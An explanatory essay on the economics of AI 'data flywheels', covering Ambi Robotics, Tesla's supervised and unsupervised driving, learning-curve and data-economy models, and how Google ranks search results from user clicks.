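# How Early Commercial Use of AI Pays for Data, Experience and Greater Autonomy

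## How paid use, data and autonomy feed one another

Companies often sell AI systems that cannot yet do a whole job alone. For example, a car may steer itself while its owner watches the road, or a robot may sort parcels while a person handles the ones it drops. Sales fund further development, and customers' use of the systems produces data for training a better version. The company can then give that version more of the job, sell it, and repeat the process. The industry usually calls the data part of this cycle the data flywheel, in which use of a product yields data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use.

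Ambi Robotics, a maker of warehouse robots, has completed the cycle from paid use to data to a better model once. Starting in 2018, the company trained robot arms in simulation to pick up parcels, and it put more than 80 sorting machines to work for e-commerce shippers. By January 2025 the machines had run for over 200,000 hours. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, describes how Ambi's engineers used about a tenth of the resulting records to train a general model of how parcels look and lie in three dimensions. The model first practised reconstructing one camera's view from another's, using 20 million unlabelled images. The engineers then tuned it for two tasks. Its error was 19% lower than that of the model then running in the warehouses when estimating distances from a pair of images, and 16% lower when predicting whether a suction grip would hold.

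That same month, Ambi Robotics (2025) launched a second product, which stacks boxes on pallets. According to Ambi Robotics (2026), the stacker reached the market three times faster than the sorter had because it reused the sorter's software. Ambi has since combined the stacker with another firm's trailer-unloading robots, so that machines handle packages from the trailer through the receiving area, according to Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* (2026). The company also licenses its robots' skills to other manufacturers, which brings in income and more data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ambi Robotics advances physical AI by licensing its hard-earned robot skills* (2026).

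These figures are the company's own, and the two error rates come from test images, not from counts of dropped parcels. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi, writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that the sorters drop a package a few times an hour and human operators then help out. The loop began with simulation, which produced a product good enough to sell, and the records from use came later.

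### Money and records

The loop has two channels. In the revenue channel, income from a product pays for computing, staff, vehicles or bought data. In the data channel, records of real use directly improve the system. At Ambi the two depend on each other, because records are of little use unless the company can afford to train on them. By early 2025 its engineers had left nine tenths of their records unused, citing cost and computing power.

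Either channel can also run alone. Hagiu (2024), an economist at Boston University, gives the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for companies, in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. OpenAI collects a fee and the customer's own copy improves as its staff use it, but none of that learning reaches the general model. Hagiu calls this within-user learning, as opposed to across-user learning, where one customer's records improve the product for the next customer. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, is an even clearer case. It took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees and a margin above 90%, and it did not even have ratings or reviews. Buyers go there because sellers do, though an outsider who saw only the site's growth could mistake that for a data flywheel.

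Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing, is the closest example of collecting data without revenue. The first units will go to what Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) calls the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and collect training data. No customer pays for this work, so Tesla's car and energy businesses have to. Other companies pay human trainers to steer robots by remote control through the same chore, such as folding a towel, again and again. Fleets used this way only cost money until somebody sells what they produce.

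### Learning from use, and working without a supervisor

Training data are the examples that engineers use to adjust a model's internal numbers. A record of use becomes a good example only if it comes with a feedback signal, some sign of whether the system did well, such as whether a parcel stayed on a robot's gripper or whether a driver grabbed the wheel. These signals vary widely in quality. Hagiu counts Google search and Spotify among the rare products with naturally strong feedback, because use quickly and clearly reveals what people wanted. In credit scoring, useful information may arrive very slowly. *The Data Flywheel Assumption* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, claims that most teams that ship AI features have logs but no data flywheel.

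In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it toward those that receive a higher reward. Tesla (2026) described this process on an earnings call, saying that its Optimus robot attempts tasks and learns from both failures and successes. The method suits the loop between paid use, data and autonomy because a working system produces its own attempts.

In supervised operation the system acts while a person watches and can correct or stop it. In unsupervised operation it acts with no person watching each action. (Neither has anything to do with "supervised learning", which means training on labelled examples.) For road vehicles the engineering body SAE International draws finer distinctions:

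| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches all the time |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing, under those conditions |
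| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

The move from level 2 to level 4 matters most for the loop because it can remove the need for a driver to watch the road, and with it the driver's wage. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software it sells to car owners, is at level 2, and Tesla states in its small print that the software "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The robot taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are at level 4. They still call on remote human helpers when they encounter something unfamiliar, so even "unsupervised" driving employs some people.

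The "set conditions" in the table are the roads, weather or kinds of task in which a system is permitted or designed to work, known as its operating domain. One company can be at different stages in different domains. In July 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi service had a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area while it was expanding unsupervised rides in six cities in Texas and Florida.

Exposure is the amount of operation, in miles, hours or tasks, over which failures are counted. Miles driven with a human ready to brake are weak evidence about a car that drives without one. In December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles for Robotaxi, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised miles.

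### From aircraft factories to the flywheel

The idea that production teaches the producer is much older than AI. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type was close to

bN^(−1/3),

where b is the labour for the first one. Each doubling of N multiplies the hours by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, so a factory saves roughly a fifth every time its cumulative output doubles, and it must build eight times as many airframes to halve the labour on the last. The gains continue but they cost more and more output.

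Economists of the 1950s treated technical progress as something that arrived with time, which Kenneth Arrow considered "a confession of ignorance". *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) made progress depend on experience instead. Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow had concluded from psychological theories of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Arrow therefore measured experience by cumulative investment, since every new machine changes the work. Goldberg makes a similar point about robots. Factories run thousands of them round the clock, but a welding arm that repeats one motion all year gives a general model little to learn from.

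*Learning and Forgetting*, a later study of aircraft production, found that experience fades with time and that only part of it carries over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. Experience lowers costs, but lower costs also attract buyers, whose orders add to experience. A chart of falling cost against rising output therefore cannot separate the two effects, and neither can a chart of an AI product's quality against its number of users.

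In Wright's factory the workers learned from experience, whereas in a flywheel the product improves with data from its customers. According to Sketchplanations' *virtuous cycle*, Amazon was already using that phrase in 2001, though it then referred to the pull of a growing marketplace. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* applies the phrase to machine learning, where adoption sends new user data back to the algorithm, the product improves, and further adoption follows. The paper also raises a difficulty for firms that hire an outside supplier to build the algorithm, because the extra data can change how hard the supplier works to improve it. NVIDIA's *Data Flywheel* uses "flywheel" more narrowly, for a loop in which a business refines its models with its own data and feedback, whether or not it gains new customers.

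### Four links, and what would break them

Paid use can lead to autonomy only if four conditions hold. Early products must earn enough to matter, their use must produce data needed for the next step, and those data must improve capability. Safety evidence, meaning information that narrows the plausible range of how often and how badly a system fails, must also arrive in time for each step.

Many products are worth nothing below some threshold of performance, and *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) gives the self-driving car as an example. A human supervisor lowers the threshold, because the system then only has to be useful while somebody watches. Tesla sells a supervised system of this kind, called Full Self-Driving. It reported 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, although *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M,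 counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the count includes people who bought the software outright, some of them years ago. New customers in the US pay $99 a month. On its July earnings call, Tesla said monthly subscribers made up 45% of its nearly 1.5 million paying customers. If all of those subscribers paid the US price, they would bring in about $200 million a quarter. Tesla spent $2.37 billion on research and development in the quarter covered by that call.

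The comparison is rough because the spending also covers trucks and robots, and the income excludes sales of cars that people bought for the software. Tesla's managers say the software is now a main reason customers come in. Still, the subscriptions seem to contribute to the spending rather than finance it. Evidence would disprove this link if it showed that income from early products is small compared with the cost of the next step, and that developers would have taken that step anyway with money from investors or other businesses.

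Goldberg makes the strongest case that commercial use yields the right data for robots. A person would take about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest set of remote-control robot data in 2025 held about one year of data. Simulation works well for flying and walking but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a glass fall. Internet video does not give precise three-dimensional motion. The remaining source is robots at work, and Ambi's robots had collected 22 years of data in four years. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take some 18,000 years, so working robots can supply enough data only if fleets are far larger or robots can learn from far less data than language models do.

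Ambi's own test supports the link. When its engineers pre-trained on public image sets instead of warehouse images, the error in judging distance rose by 23%. They do not give the sizes of the public sets, so quantity may explain part of the gap. The link would not hold if a rival with no customers reached the same performance on simulated, public or purchased data. Hagiu thinks these alternatives are usually available, since buying data is easier than acquiring users. The link would also fail if everyday use kept producing easy cases and hardly any of the hard ones a system must handle to reach the next level.

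Even the right kind of data may not improve a system enough for it to work unsupervised. Tucker and colleagues assume that performance always rises with more data, but that each additional unit eventually helps less than the one before. Ambi had seen no significant levelling-off by early 2025, but its engineers were increasing the data by orders of magnitude, and each further increase means collecting and processing ten times as much. Ambi also reported that its sorter had improved by over 55% since launch, but this does not show that data caused the improvement. Goldberg credits the company's success to a mixture of learned models and conventional engineering, and The Robot Report describes a continuing debate among roboticists over which of the two deserves the effort. An experiment could isolate the effect of data by holding the model, computing and engineering fixed and adding only records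 of use. If failures then barely fell, or levelled off before the system was reliable enough to work unsupervised, data from use would not lead to autonomy, even if the product sold well.

Safety evidence is the part of this cycle with the least room for error. Robotaxi opened in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front seat of each car. Tesla then moved the monitors to a chase car, and by September 2026 it had mostly replaced them with occasional remote control (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). That July, when unsupervised rides were already running in six cities, the company cited 380,000 unsupervised miles and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Dow responded that an average American drives more than that in a lifetime, and that government documents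 had noted at least 17 incidents by May. Tesla says that in every reported case someone else hit a stationary Tesla.

Six weeks later the total was a million miles. But by then the fleet was running early builds of a new software version, and miles driven on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. A new version can be ready after one training run, while evidence about rare crashes builds up only as fast as the cars can drive. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that in October Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the following year, a far wider operating domain than a few mapped-out service areas. Tesla does have a reason to be careful, since Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors that a single injury would make headlines worldwide and lead regulators to act against the programme.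 The link between experience and autonomy breaks when a developer removes the supervisor or widens the domain before the system has enough experience to rule out a worse failure rate than that of the people it replaces.

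## The economics of learning from paying customers

Whether a company can turn a poor product into a good one by selling it depends on how much data each sale yields and how quickly old data go out of date. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026, *Review of Economic Studies*) expresses both in equations. The model covers firms in general and treats data as a by-product of sales.

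### How knowledge grows and goes stale

In the model, a firm rents capital k and produces k^α units of a good. The exponent α is less than 1, so doubling the capital less than doubles the output. The quality of the good depends on how close the firm's method is to the best method for that period, which the firm has to forecast. Farboodi and Veldkamp don't specify what the firm forecasts. It could be demand, staffing needs or, for a maker of warehouse robots, the right way to grip next month's parcels. The best method drifts over time, and each period a random disturbance that no data could predict shifts it a little further.

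Selling the good produces clues about where the best method is heading. The number of data points is

n = z × k^α,

where z is the amount of data the firm gets out of each unit it makes. Two firms with the same sales can therefore learn at very different speeds. A high z costs money, too. Hagiu points out that firms of this kind pay continually to gather, clean and secure their data, and that they often need people in the loop.

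The firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, is one divided by its expected squared forecasting error, so a firm with Ω = 2 has half the squared error of a firm with Ω = 1. Knowledge moves from one period to the next by the rule

Ω(t+1) = 1 / (ρ²/Ω(t) + σ_θ²) + n/σ_ε².

The first term is the old knowledge that still applies, where ρ measures how far the best method persists from one period to the next and σ_θ² is the variance of its random drift. The second term adds the new data, which count for less when they are noisier, where σ_ε² is the variance of the noise in a single data point. Data the firm buys enter the sum in the same way as its own.

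Suppose that ρ = 1, σ_θ² = 0.1 and σ_ε² = 1, and that a firm starts with Ω = 1. Drift alone cuts its knowledge to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the firm collects n = 0.05 data points, it ends the period at about 0.96, so it forecasts worse than before even though it has been learning from customers all along. With n = 0.2 it reaches about 1.11. The break-even point is about 0.09. (The fractions are harmless, since one "data point" can stand for any fixed number of records.)

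The break-even point rises steeply as the firm learns, because a more precise estimate loses more when its target moves. At Ω = 10, drift destroys half of the firm's knowledge every period, and the firm needs 5 data points to replace what it loses, 55 times as many as at Ω = 1.

How much of this applies to an AI product depends on how quickly the things it has to learn change. With no drift (ρ = 1 and σ_θ² = 0), knowledge never shrinks, and even small amounts of data add up. The way a cardboard box slips off a suction cup changes little from year to year, while roadworks and software libraries change constantly.

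### The trap for firms with little data

So far n has been fixed. In the full model it depends on Ω, because better forecasts raise quality and higher quality makes each unit more profitable, so the firm produces more. This feedback is the data flywheel, and a simplified version shows how it behaves. In this version, sales rise in step with quality, so the firm collects 1 − 1/Ω data points each period, or none if Ω is 1 or less. Drift and noise are unchanged.

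| Knowledge at the start (Ω) | Data collected | Data needed to stand still | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 | +0.08 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 3.2 | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.09 |

A firm survives only if its starting knowledge, Ω, is above about 1.13, so a small initial difference can decide its fate. A firm that starts at 1.1 collects too little data to offset the drift, sells less in the next period, and keeps declining until it has no customers. A firm that starts at 1.3 follows an S-curve over time. Its knowledge rises slowly at first, fastest near Ω = 2, and then more slowly until it settles around 2.9, more than double its starting level.

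Firms in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, by contrast, look ahead and value the data that a sale will bring. Their Proposition 1 still gives an S-curve, but only if, among other conditions, α is below one half, demand for the good is strong, and it is cheap for the firm to start using more data. Under some other settings, growth slows from the beginning.

The result also concerns a single newcomer among firms that already know a lot. When a whole industry starts with little data, good products are scarce, so prices are high, and those high prices speed up every firm's learning. The maker of the first parcel-sorting robot has no rival robot makers, but its customers can already hire people who sort parcels well, and the cost of that labour limits what the maker can charge for a clumsy robot.

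### Who pays for the climb

A firm can escape the trap by producing more than its current profits justify, because output brings data. Proposition 2 of the paper describes when a loss is unavoidable. The newcomer has no data and only a rough idea of the best method, and Farboodi and Veldkamp set its starting knowledge at 1/σ_θ². (With the numbers above, that would be Ω = 10, so the firm in the table starts with a much vaguer idea than the proposition assumes.) The newcomer's expected squared error is then σ_θ² plus the variance of the unpredictable disturbance. If errors that large give the product negative quality, the firm cannot expect a profit in any period unless it has expected a loss in an earlier one.

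If the firm produces at once, it makes something nobody would pay for. If it buys data first, it spends money before it has anything to sell. If it does neither, it stays at zero for good. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare the early losses to those of Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became very profitable.

Investors can cover such losses, and the model allows them as long as later profits make up for them. A firm's accounts record only the data it has bought, so they miss what it learned from its own customers. In one simulation, the unrecorded part grows from 15% to 30% of a young firm's market value, which gives investors a reason to back a company whose accounts look poor.

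*Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Veldkamp, Farboodi and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier, simpler version of the model to study small newcomers that get more data from each sale than the incumbents do. The newcomers lose money at first but learn fast, and they overtake the incumbents if they can finance this first phase. They overtake sooner where the best method changes quickly, because the incumbents' old data is then worth less. The theory therefore fits Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks that has run up large losses, as well as it fits companies that cover their own costs.

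A firm can fund its learning from a profitable niche instead of from investors, because Proposition 2 applies only where a product made without data has negative quality. For some tasks, mistakes matter so little that even a crude product is worth buying from the first day. Human supervisors, like the operators beside Ambi's sorters, make a crude product worth buying for other tasks.

The niche must still yield enough data, or enough profit to buy more. At Ω = 1, a firm that collects 0.05 data points a period may be profitable today while its knowledge shrinks. Buying another 0.04 a period would roughly stop the decline, so the revenue channel can make up for a weak data channel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two channels similarly for AI developers. A firm's revenue pays for the computing it uses to run experiments, train models and operate them, and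 the firm's growth also generates data.

What the firm learns in the niche must also apply to its next task. Farboodi and Veldkamp extend their model to products with many attributes, where a firm learns most about the attributes that matter most in what it sells. In the model, these attributes change independently, so knowing about one doesn't help with another. A company that sold only motorway driving would learn a lot about changing lanes but nothing about pedestrians at crossings. Real tasks overlap more than this, and the more they overlap, the more useful a niche is as a first step.

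A company can collect some data only by selling its product and recording how people respond to it. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of x.ai, a start-up (not Elon Musk's xAI) whose software arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google, despite its enormous stores of email and calendars, had no usable data at all, because its archives contained no exchanges in which a software agent proposed a time and a person replied.

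### Why more data eventually helps less

The firm in the table stopped near Ω = 2.9 partly because a larger stock of knowledge loses more to drift. Each addition also improves the product less. Raising Ω from 1 to 2 removes half a unit of squared error, while going from 10 to 11 removes less than a hundredth of a unit. A firm that collected a constant 0.2 data points a period would end up at about Ω = 1.5, and one that collected four times as many would reach only about 3.3.

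Forecasting errors cannot fall below zero, and the unpredictable disturbance keeps even a perfectly informed firm from making a perfect product. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove more generally (Proposition 4) that data alone could sustain growth for ever only if perfect forecasts made output infinite and nothing relevant about the next period were truly random. They consider both conditions unrealistic.

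They also estimate how far the US economy has already moved along the curve, measuring knowledge by the accuracy of public companies' sales forecasts. In 2003, unlimited data would have raised GDP by almost 30%. By 2018, the remaining gain was 12%. This estimate concerns business forecasting, so the returns researchers measured in search engines are more relevant evidence for AI products.

The quality of the algorithm changes how much the data are worth. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, works this out for one of the simplest statistical methods, a straight line fitted to n observations. If the firm's technology can explain at most a share S of the variation in some outcome, then the share it actually explains is approximately

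S × n / (n + 1/S − 1).

With S = 0.5, ten observations explain 45% of the variation, a hundred explain 49.5%, and no amount of data can explain more than 50%. If better technology raises S to 0.8, ten observations explain 78%. More data and better technology reinforce each other at first, but beyond a certain number of observations each makes the other less necessary. That number is 171 when S is 0.1 and 3 when S is 0.5. Colla Rizzi gives the example of Google Translate, which came to depend less on specialised data once it adopted neural networks that transfer knowledge from one language to another. Those networks are far more complicated than a straight line, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

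Even when more data improves accuracy only slightly, it can add a lot of income. Hagiu and Wright discuss driver-assistance systems such as Mobileye's, which warn of collisions and lane departures. A moderate amount of driving data might bring such a system to 90% accuracy, and 99% would take far more. Yet the last fraction of a percent can be worth the most, because it may make the technology safe enough for wide use. If errors fell in exact proportion to the data, going from 90% to 99.99% would take a thousand times as much. A company's accuracy gains can therefore slow long before its income starts to rise quickly, and it has to survive the period in between. Farboodi and Veldkamp's quality function has no such period, because quality rises by the same amount with each unit reduction in squared error.

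The long-run limit does not apply when data are used for research and development. In this version of the model, a product keeps its past quality gains, and data determine the size of the next improvement. Suppose the largest possible improvement is 1 and the squared error, including the unpredictable part, stays at 0.4. Quality then rises by roughly 0.6 every period without end, even though the forecasts never get better. Additional data still increase the size of each improvement by less and less, but the improvements accumulate. Farboodi and Veldkamp add that this version makes sense only if transaction records can help people discover new technologies. Engineers who use a log of dropped parcels to retune a robot's grip will run into the usual limit, but they might get past it if the log helps them invent a better gripper.

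### When learning protects the firm that is ahead

A company can have plenty of data and still gain no lasting lead from it. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model competition between firms that all improve by learning from their customers. In their 2020 working paper, which has nearly the same title, an entrant beats an incumbent if its product would create at least as much value as the incumbent's over all future periods, with later periods counting for less. Part of each product's value is independent of data, and part comes from learning and grows with past use. Firms set prices every period, and a firm that expects to gain a lot from future learning can afford to sell below cost today.

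In a simple example, an incumbent and an entrant sell products that are equal apart from learning. The incumbent has learned all it can, which adds 10 to the value of its product in every period. The entrant's learning adds nothing in the first period and 15 in every period after that. If each period counts 10% less than the one before, the entrant's learning is worth the same as a steady 13.5 per period. The entrant wins the market immediately by pricing below cost to make up for a product that is initially worse by 10. If the improvement took five periods, the entrant's learning would be worth only a steady 8.9, and the incumbent would keep the market. As in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the entrant must be able to fund its early losses.

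The same rule applies whether a product learns across users or, like a household thermostat, within one user. But for the same learning curve, the winner earns more when it learns across users. When a product learns within one user, customers know that switching to the rival will become less attractive the longer they stay with the winner, so they demand a lower price at the start.

Learning within one user helps a firm keep existing customers but gives it no edge in attracting new ones. Learning across users does help attract new customers, as long as extra data still improve the product at the incumbent's scale and rivals cannot get similar data elsewhere. Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now faces strong competitors because a thermostat can learn enough from a modest amount of use. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video to train software to spot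 shoplifters, but other start-ups can acquire similar footage fairly easily.

Hagiu and Wright expect a product to be best protected from competitors when it learns both from each customer's own use and from the data of all its customers. A customer who leaves then loses a product tailored to them, and one who joins a small rival also loses the benefit of everyone else's data. Each customer therefore wants to use the product they expect others to use. In the working paper, this can let an incumbent hold off a better entrant because people expect it to, even if both products are free and anyone can switch. Google search and Bing may be an example.

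Better learning technology can help either the incumbent or the entrant. If neither firm yet has enough data to benefit from learning, a method that lowers the threshold for both helps the incumbent, which is closer to reaching it. Once both are improving, a method that lets both reach the end of the learning curve sooner helps the entrant, because it shortens the incumbent's lead.

### Why competition discourages exploration

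Learning sometimes requires a firm to try something other than its current best guess. Farboodi and Veldkamp's firms never face this choice. They always use their best guess, and how much they learn depends on how much they sell and on the data they buy. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies firms that do face it. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A "greedy" player always pulls the lever that looks best so far. An exploring player sometimes tries the others, which gives up a little money now but may reveal a better lever. Greedy players do badly in many such problems when they play alone.

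In the model of Aridor and colleagues, two firms face the same bandit problem. Customers arrive one at a time and pick a firm, and each firm learns only from the customers who pick it. The firms compete on quality, not price. If every customer picks the firm with the higher expected quality, each firm's best strategy is to be greedy, always choosing the option that currently looks best, whatever the other firm does. A firm that explores serves its early customers slightly worse, so the next ones go elsewhere and it has nobody left to learn from. In simulations where customers instead judged each firm by its recent record, the greedy firm still won often, but not always.

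The outcome changes if a small share of customers choose at random. These customers keep supplying data while a firm explores, so a firm with a sufficiently better learning method wins all the other customers after an initial phase. A head start has a similar effect. In the simulations, the first firm to enter had reason to explore, while a latecomer often did best by being greedy. Even a small lead in data grew into a large difference in market share, so Aridor and colleagues doubt that diminishing returns are enough to stop a leader from pulling away. A curve of returns to data measured on one firm alone leaves out the customers and data that a firm with a small lead takes from its rivals.

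For a company that sells a supervised driving system, exploring might mean letting the car attempt a difficult left turn that the driver may have to finish. Customers with good alternatives will not put up with many awkward attempts, so a market with little competition can protect the company's learning as well as its income. But a failed left turn can do much more harm than a failed experiment in the bandit model, which only slightly lowers the quality a customer receives.

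### Accidents, rare events and changing tasks

None of these models includes accidents. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's main model, a bad method hurts only the firm's own product and income, and under that assumption the market outcome is efficient (Proposition 5). When they let firms use data to take one another's customers, each firm's data harm the others, and firms invest too much and produce too much data. A crash can likewise harm someone who took no part in the sale, such as a pedestrian. A company that ignored this harm would sell too early and too widely, and its wish for more data would add to the temptation.

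The equation for knowledge does not fit rare events either. Every data point in it adds the same amount, but most records from real driving are routine. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million trips, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. Expected squared error is also an average, so many small successes can outweigh one disaster.

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the best method drifts at the same rate whatever the firm does. In practice, a company changes the task itself when it removes a supervisor or widens the operating domain. If a firm at Ω = 10 launches a product that shifts the best method by an amount with a variance of 1, ten times the ordinary drift, its knowledge falls to about 0.9 before any new data arrive. That is below the level at which the firm in the first example started. The yield of data per sale can drop at the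 same time, because engineers no longer learn about mistakes from a driver taking the wheel. The model holds this yield, z, constant, so its firms never have to replace the lessons that a supervisor used to supply.

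## What clicks taught search engines, and where more data stops helping

Search engines have learned from their users for decades, and a bad result usually wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. That makes them a fairly clean test of whether data from use improve a product. A lawsuit has also made their workings unusually public. In 2020 the US Department of Justice and most of the states sued Google over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The findings of fact in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describe how Google uses clicks to rank results.

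### How a click becomes a ranking

When someone clicks a search result, Google records the choice and much of the person's surrounding behavior, such as where they hovered the pointer, how they scrolled, and whether and how quickly they returned to the results. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed them. One internal Google document describes the principle this way: "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good."

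The fullest of these records belongs to a system called Glue. In *United States v. Google LLC*, a later opinion on remedies, the judge in the case described it as a "super query log" (Mehta, 2025). Google keeps 13 months of it, according to an exhibit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025). Search Engine Roundtable reported elsewhere that each entry holds the query's text and language, the user's location and device, what the results page showed, and what the person clicked or hovered over and for how long. Google needs to know what it showed because people can only click on links they see, and they favour those near the top.

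A related system, Navboost, pairs queries with the pages people chose. Suppose 1,000 people search for the same phrase, 600 click the fourth link and stay there, and most of those who try the first link come straight back. The next person who searches for the phrase will probably be happier with the fourth page at the top, even if no program has interpreted the text. Engineers call this memorisation. Another memorising system learns which words should appear on a relevant page, so a search for "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" favours pages that mention the White House.

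User data also help before ranking begins. A search engine has to decide which pages to visit and how often, and popular sites such as the *New York Times* need frequent visits. Google sorts its index, the database of pages it can return, into tiers and rebuilds some more often than others to keep them fresh. Records of users' queries show which subjects the index must cover, though witnesses disagreed about whether clicks, as opposed to queries, matter much at this stage. When people misspell a query and then retype it, the system learns from the two versions how to correct the same mistake for others.

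From about 2015, Google added ranking models that generalise from situations where it has many clicks to those where it has few. The older systems train on up to a trillion examples, while the newer ones need about a billion. Better technology replaced a great deal of data, much as Colla Rizzi's formula for the value of data would suggest, but the newer models still train on user data. Google also kept Navboost, which does better than language models on some tasks, such as finding fresh results. Google's engineers also value being able to understand the older systems.

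### How far ahead Google is

Google handled almost 90% of US searches in 2020, and almost 95% of those made on phones. Microsoft's Bing, the runner-up, handled about 6% of all US searches. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of records, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many.

Google also receives a wider range of queries than Bing. The economist Michael Whinston examined 3.7 million distinct phrases that people entered into the two search engines in one week. They entered 93% of these only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both. On phones, the Google-only share was 98.4%.

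These percentages overstate the gap in useful knowledge, because people phrase the same aim in many ways. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, mostly Microsoft researchers) grouped queries whose users had ended up on similar pages. A set of 1.1 billion rare queries contained only about a tenth as many distinct aims. But a search engine finds these connections through clicks, so the engine with the most traffic can link more of its rare queries to common ones it already answers well.

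### Buying the next query

Google search is free for users, and advertisers bid for places on the results page. Their payments rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021. Bing's advertising brought in less than $12 billion in 2022.

Google spends much of this income to get more searches. In 2021 it paid over $26 billion to browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers that made it the default search engine, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. About half of all US queries came through the places these contracts covered. In a passage that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, Mehta describes a data flywheel in which a larger audience attracts advertisers, whose money funds investment and more default placements, which bring in more data.

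Google uses its revenue to pay for default positions that bring it data, so its growth alone can't show how much learning from clicks has helped it. Defaults clearly affect which search engine people use. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing has about 80% of searches. Yet Google has about 80% of searches on Windows computers overall, even though Edge comes with them. Google already had that share when it launched its own browser, Chrome. The court thought that Google's quality and brand recognition had probably weakened the default's effect, and that Chrome's later popularity reinforced Google's lead. Mehta also credited Google's engineers and steady innovation, and declined to treat the contracts as the only cause of its dominance.

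Neeva tried to break into this cycle. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded the company in 2019 and raised more than $70 million. According to Tech Policy Press, Neeva built its own index and a ranking model that relied heavily on AI. It used machine learning to correct spelling without relying entirely on user data, and it offered AI-generated results to set itself apart. When it closed its search engine in 2023, its founders said that getting people to try a new search engine had been harder than getting them to pay for one.

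Machine learning made up for only part of the data that the search engine Neeva lacked. Its co-founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, testified that choosing the most relevant pages for a query still "benefits enormously from query click information". He also blamed Google's payments to phone makers and browser developers, which gave them a strong reason not to switch search engines. Because Neeva lacked both data and a way to reach users, we can't tell from its failure which mattered more.

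### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied the two problems separately. In the spring of 2024 they recruited 2,354 people in the US who searched on desktop or laptop computers and who agreed to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers 1,461 of them, after the economists had dropped people who searched too little, gave inconsistent answers or left early. About 96% mostly used Google at the start, and the economists assigned these users at random to four groups:

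| Group | What the economists did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | No change in search engine use |
| Active choice | Made people choose a default search engine | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked for a fresh choice | At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of these chose to stay |

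Hardly anyone wanted Bing before trying it, but a third of those who used it for two weeks kept it. In an exit survey, two thirds of the people who had actively chosen to stay said Bing was better than they had expected. Inertia also played a part in the default-change group, where 42% of those who still used Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

For half of the $10 bonus group, the extension also made Bing worse by silently reversing the order of the ordinary results on each page, putting the best link at the bottom. These people rated Bing's results lower, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fall of up to 9 points. Removing most ads for some users had no clear effect either.

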